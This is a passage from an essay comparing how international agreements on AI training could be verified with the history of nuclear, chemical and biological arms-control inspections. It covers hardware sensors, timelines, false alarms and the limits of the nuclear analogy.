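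Funding for AI verification research has begun to arrive, though probably not on the scale of VELA, which paid for a worldwide seismic network. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) cites a report on hardware guarantees that the British research agency ARIA commissioned in 2025. Amodo also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes failures. This is better than much of the practice in nuclear verification. An independent team with the right to publish might have corrected the American overestimates of Soviet yields sooner.

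Nobody has yet run anything for AI like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet and American scientists measured each other's nuclear tests. Kimpson's results show why such an exercise would matter. The detector needs a recording of declared work on the operator's own chips, and a dishonest operator can secretly train a model while inspectors are making that recording. In one trial, adding 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes made the detector completely miss disguised training later. The past test yields that Washington and Moscow exchanged were open to the same kind of deception.

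In a modest first joint exercise, American and Chinese teams could run an agreed training job on the same rack, attach their own sensors and compare results. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust. Their collaboration is encouraging, but it commits neither government to anything.

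Inspectors also lack access to AI sites, and governments cannot grant all of it because private firms own most of the sites. Daley expects states to bind laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers through national law. The chemical treaty is the best precedent, since its inspectors visit hundreds of privately owned plants a year, but a brief visit is less risky for a chemical company than for an AI company, which could lose its model weights. Inspectors would also be harder to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

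Commercial tools provide the most help. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they charge for them, and they sell secure enclaves to customers who worry about theft. Inspectors can borrow these tools, just as they borrowed earthquake records and commercial satellite images. But companies built them for customers who generally want them to work, not for inspecting a data centre whose owner wants to deceive the inspector. Ansari notes that the security features on today's chips do not protect against physical attack.

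Ansari argues that AI hardware need not be impossible to break into, as long as a break-in leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's metal seals. This standard is sensible for a state's declared chips, because opening thousands of them without leaving a trace would take a lot of work. It offers less protection against a back door that a state plants in the factory, where one change could affect every chip.

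### Whether there is time

The older methods took years to mature even with money and political support. The last row of the table gives Ansari's estimate, based partly on earlier research, of six to eight years or more in total.

| Effort | Work began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying underground tests | 1959 | Reliable identification by the late 1960s | About 10 years |
| Automatic xenon systems | After 1996 | Ten experimental systems in 2006, first certified one in 2010 | Up to 14 years |
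| Wider IAEA inspections after Iraq | 1991 | Model protocol in 1997, which states could still refuse | 6 years |
| International work on test-ban monitoring | 1970s | Methods included in the 1996 treaty | About 20 years |
| Counters and similar features inside AI chips | Not yet started on a large scale | Widespread use | 6 to 8 years or more |

If chip makers began serious work on these features at the end of 2026, the features would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks the opportunity to require them will close between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. That leaves little margin, and the closing date is a rough guess about politics and industry that could easily be wrong by several years.

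Forecasts of AI itself vary much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) polled experts about a broader milestone, AI that outperforms leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median date was 2050, assuming that it happens this century. New chips would come at least five years too late on the first forecast, while the second would leave time for two consecutive programmes as long as VELA.

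With this much uncertainty, methods that suit existing data centres deserve priority. Cankaya designed the combination of taps and re-running for quick installation on chips already in use, and the sensors Kimpson tested can also be attached to those chips. AI may speed up the software side of this research, but it will probably do less to speed up manufacturing new chips and replacing old ones.

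AI verification also has to keep changing after it works. A network that could identify a nuclear test in 1970 could still identify a similar one in 1990. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need continual revision. Under most existing treaties, all the parties must agree to a revision, which took months at best and in bad years never happened. An AI treaty would do better to let a technical body adjust the rules within limits the parties set beforehand.

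### Can preparation make the problem manageable?

Baker argued in 2023 that states could verify agreements on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and compared each obstacle with one that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear missile bases. By Baker's rough calculation, inspections would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections. Baker argued that the remaining problems would be manageable if, in advance, researchers developed secure, private and affordable ways to check hardware and states set up a limited system that they could expand quickly.

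The first preparation has advanced since 2023, from sketches to laboratory trials and pilot racks. The second has hardly begun. Baker supports it by arguing that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before extending them to long-range ones. But weak systems do not always grow stronger, and strong ones can be cut back. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began exchanging declarations in the 1980s and still have no inspectors, and New START had fewer kinds of inspection than START I. An AI treaty therefore probably needs to start small, but that does not guarantee it will grow, and it might also need a shock like the one Iraq gave the IAEA.

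Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political. They warn against planning for the worst case and urge researchers to do the technical work before a political opening appears. The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit supports their warning, since excessive caution led American officials to spend years making accusations that were probably false. Seismology supports their advice to start early, since researchers had a usable method long before governments agreed to ban all tests. But technical work can go to waste, as it largely did in the Trilateral Initiative on surplus weapons material when political support faded.

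A realistic standard is harder to choose for AI. The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is roughly what a bomb requires, and a state cannot reduce that amount sixfold every year. No comparable amount of computing separates a dangerous model from a safe one. Governments could still agree on a number, but they would have to review it often and defend it as a compromise, since critics could always point to a smaller training run that might be dangerous.

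Daley argues that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better analysis finds more violations, but it also extracts more secrets from the same data, so the inspected state hands over less, which leaves more uncertainty. Domestic opponents use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better detection could therefore make agreement less likely.

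The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963 went through much of this cycle, but the cycle slowed once seismologists could identify most events from outside Soviet territory. Seismometers abroad revealed little except ground motion, so improving them gave Moscow hardly any new reason to object. Daley's argument is therefore strongest where the sensor that detects a violation also picks up secrets.

Many sensors for monitoring AI reveal sensitive information. A network tap copies data that may include a company's methods and its customers' messages. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a power cable. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what they collected and kept. INF inspectors accepted a crude version of this when they X-rayed missile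 canisters at low resolution. Nobody has shown that this approach would work for a large data centre when the inspector is a hostile state.

Another weakness is that states are reluctant to accuse each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want automatic inspections, which would address this problem. A global network would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual computing would trigger an inspection. Their data support the emphasis on sensors, since international inspectorates have used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

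An automatic trigger would have to cope with false alarms. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. Monitors could also reduce false alarms by requiring many chips to look suspicious at once, since a large training run uses many together. But a trigger strict enough to avoid constant inspections might also miss a violator who works slowly or on a few chips at a time. The Vienna centre's automatic rule for screening out earthquakes nearly screened out two North Korean nuclear tests as well, so somebody would have to keep testing the trigger against new ways of hiding violations.

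The proposal would reduce the need for states to accuse each other, but it would do less to make them accept inspections. In 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea without needing another state to accuse it, and North Korea refused. A trigger would make refusal more conspicuous, because the violator could no longer blame a hostile accuser. The trigger would work best at declared sites that already have sensors and much less well at hidden sites, where the network would have only indirect evidence.

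### Is biology the closer comparison?

Training a large model today looks more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria. It takes scarce equipment, a lot of electricity and months of work at a large site. Inspectors can count the chips, and few suppliers make them. Nuclear accounting is therefore a reasonable guide for a declared training run, although chips emit no radiation to reveal them at a border.

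A finished model is much more like a microbe. Its weights may fill about a terabyte, which an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second could send abroad in about 13 minutes. No inspector can confirm that every copy is gone, whereas OPCW inspectors could confirm that a shell had been destroyed. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but no warning. By contrast, a state with undeclared highly enriched uranium still has to make a weapon from it, which gives inspectors more time.

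AI also shares a problem with biology, which is that the same equipment can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. One group of chips can train a medical model and a tool for cyberattacks on the same day, much as one fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that chemical inspectors can often check whether a substance is present, while AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Biopreparat shows how easily a large lawful organisation can hide a forbidden project from such judgements, even when outsiders know where its buildings are.

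Developers can also make a model more capable after training. They can give it more computing time for each answer, or fine-tune it, which Ansari says usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. They can also use a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company could in principle train the large model lawfully under inspection, then use it to produce a capable small one at a site too small for anyone to notice.

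Training models across scattered sites would weaken the nuclear comparison further. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Ansari cites doubts about whether the method can keep up with the leading models. If it does, a violator could divide a training run among many sites that would each look like an ordinary business.

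The comparison depends on what a treaty tries to control. A limit on the largest training runs could draw on much of the nuclear experience if states agree on it while those runs still need large sites. A ban on possessing or using a certain kind of model would face most of the difficulties that have prevented inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Training is also gradually becoming more like the biological case as its computing needs fall, so a threshold that inspectors could enforce in 2027 may be much harder to enforce by 2030.
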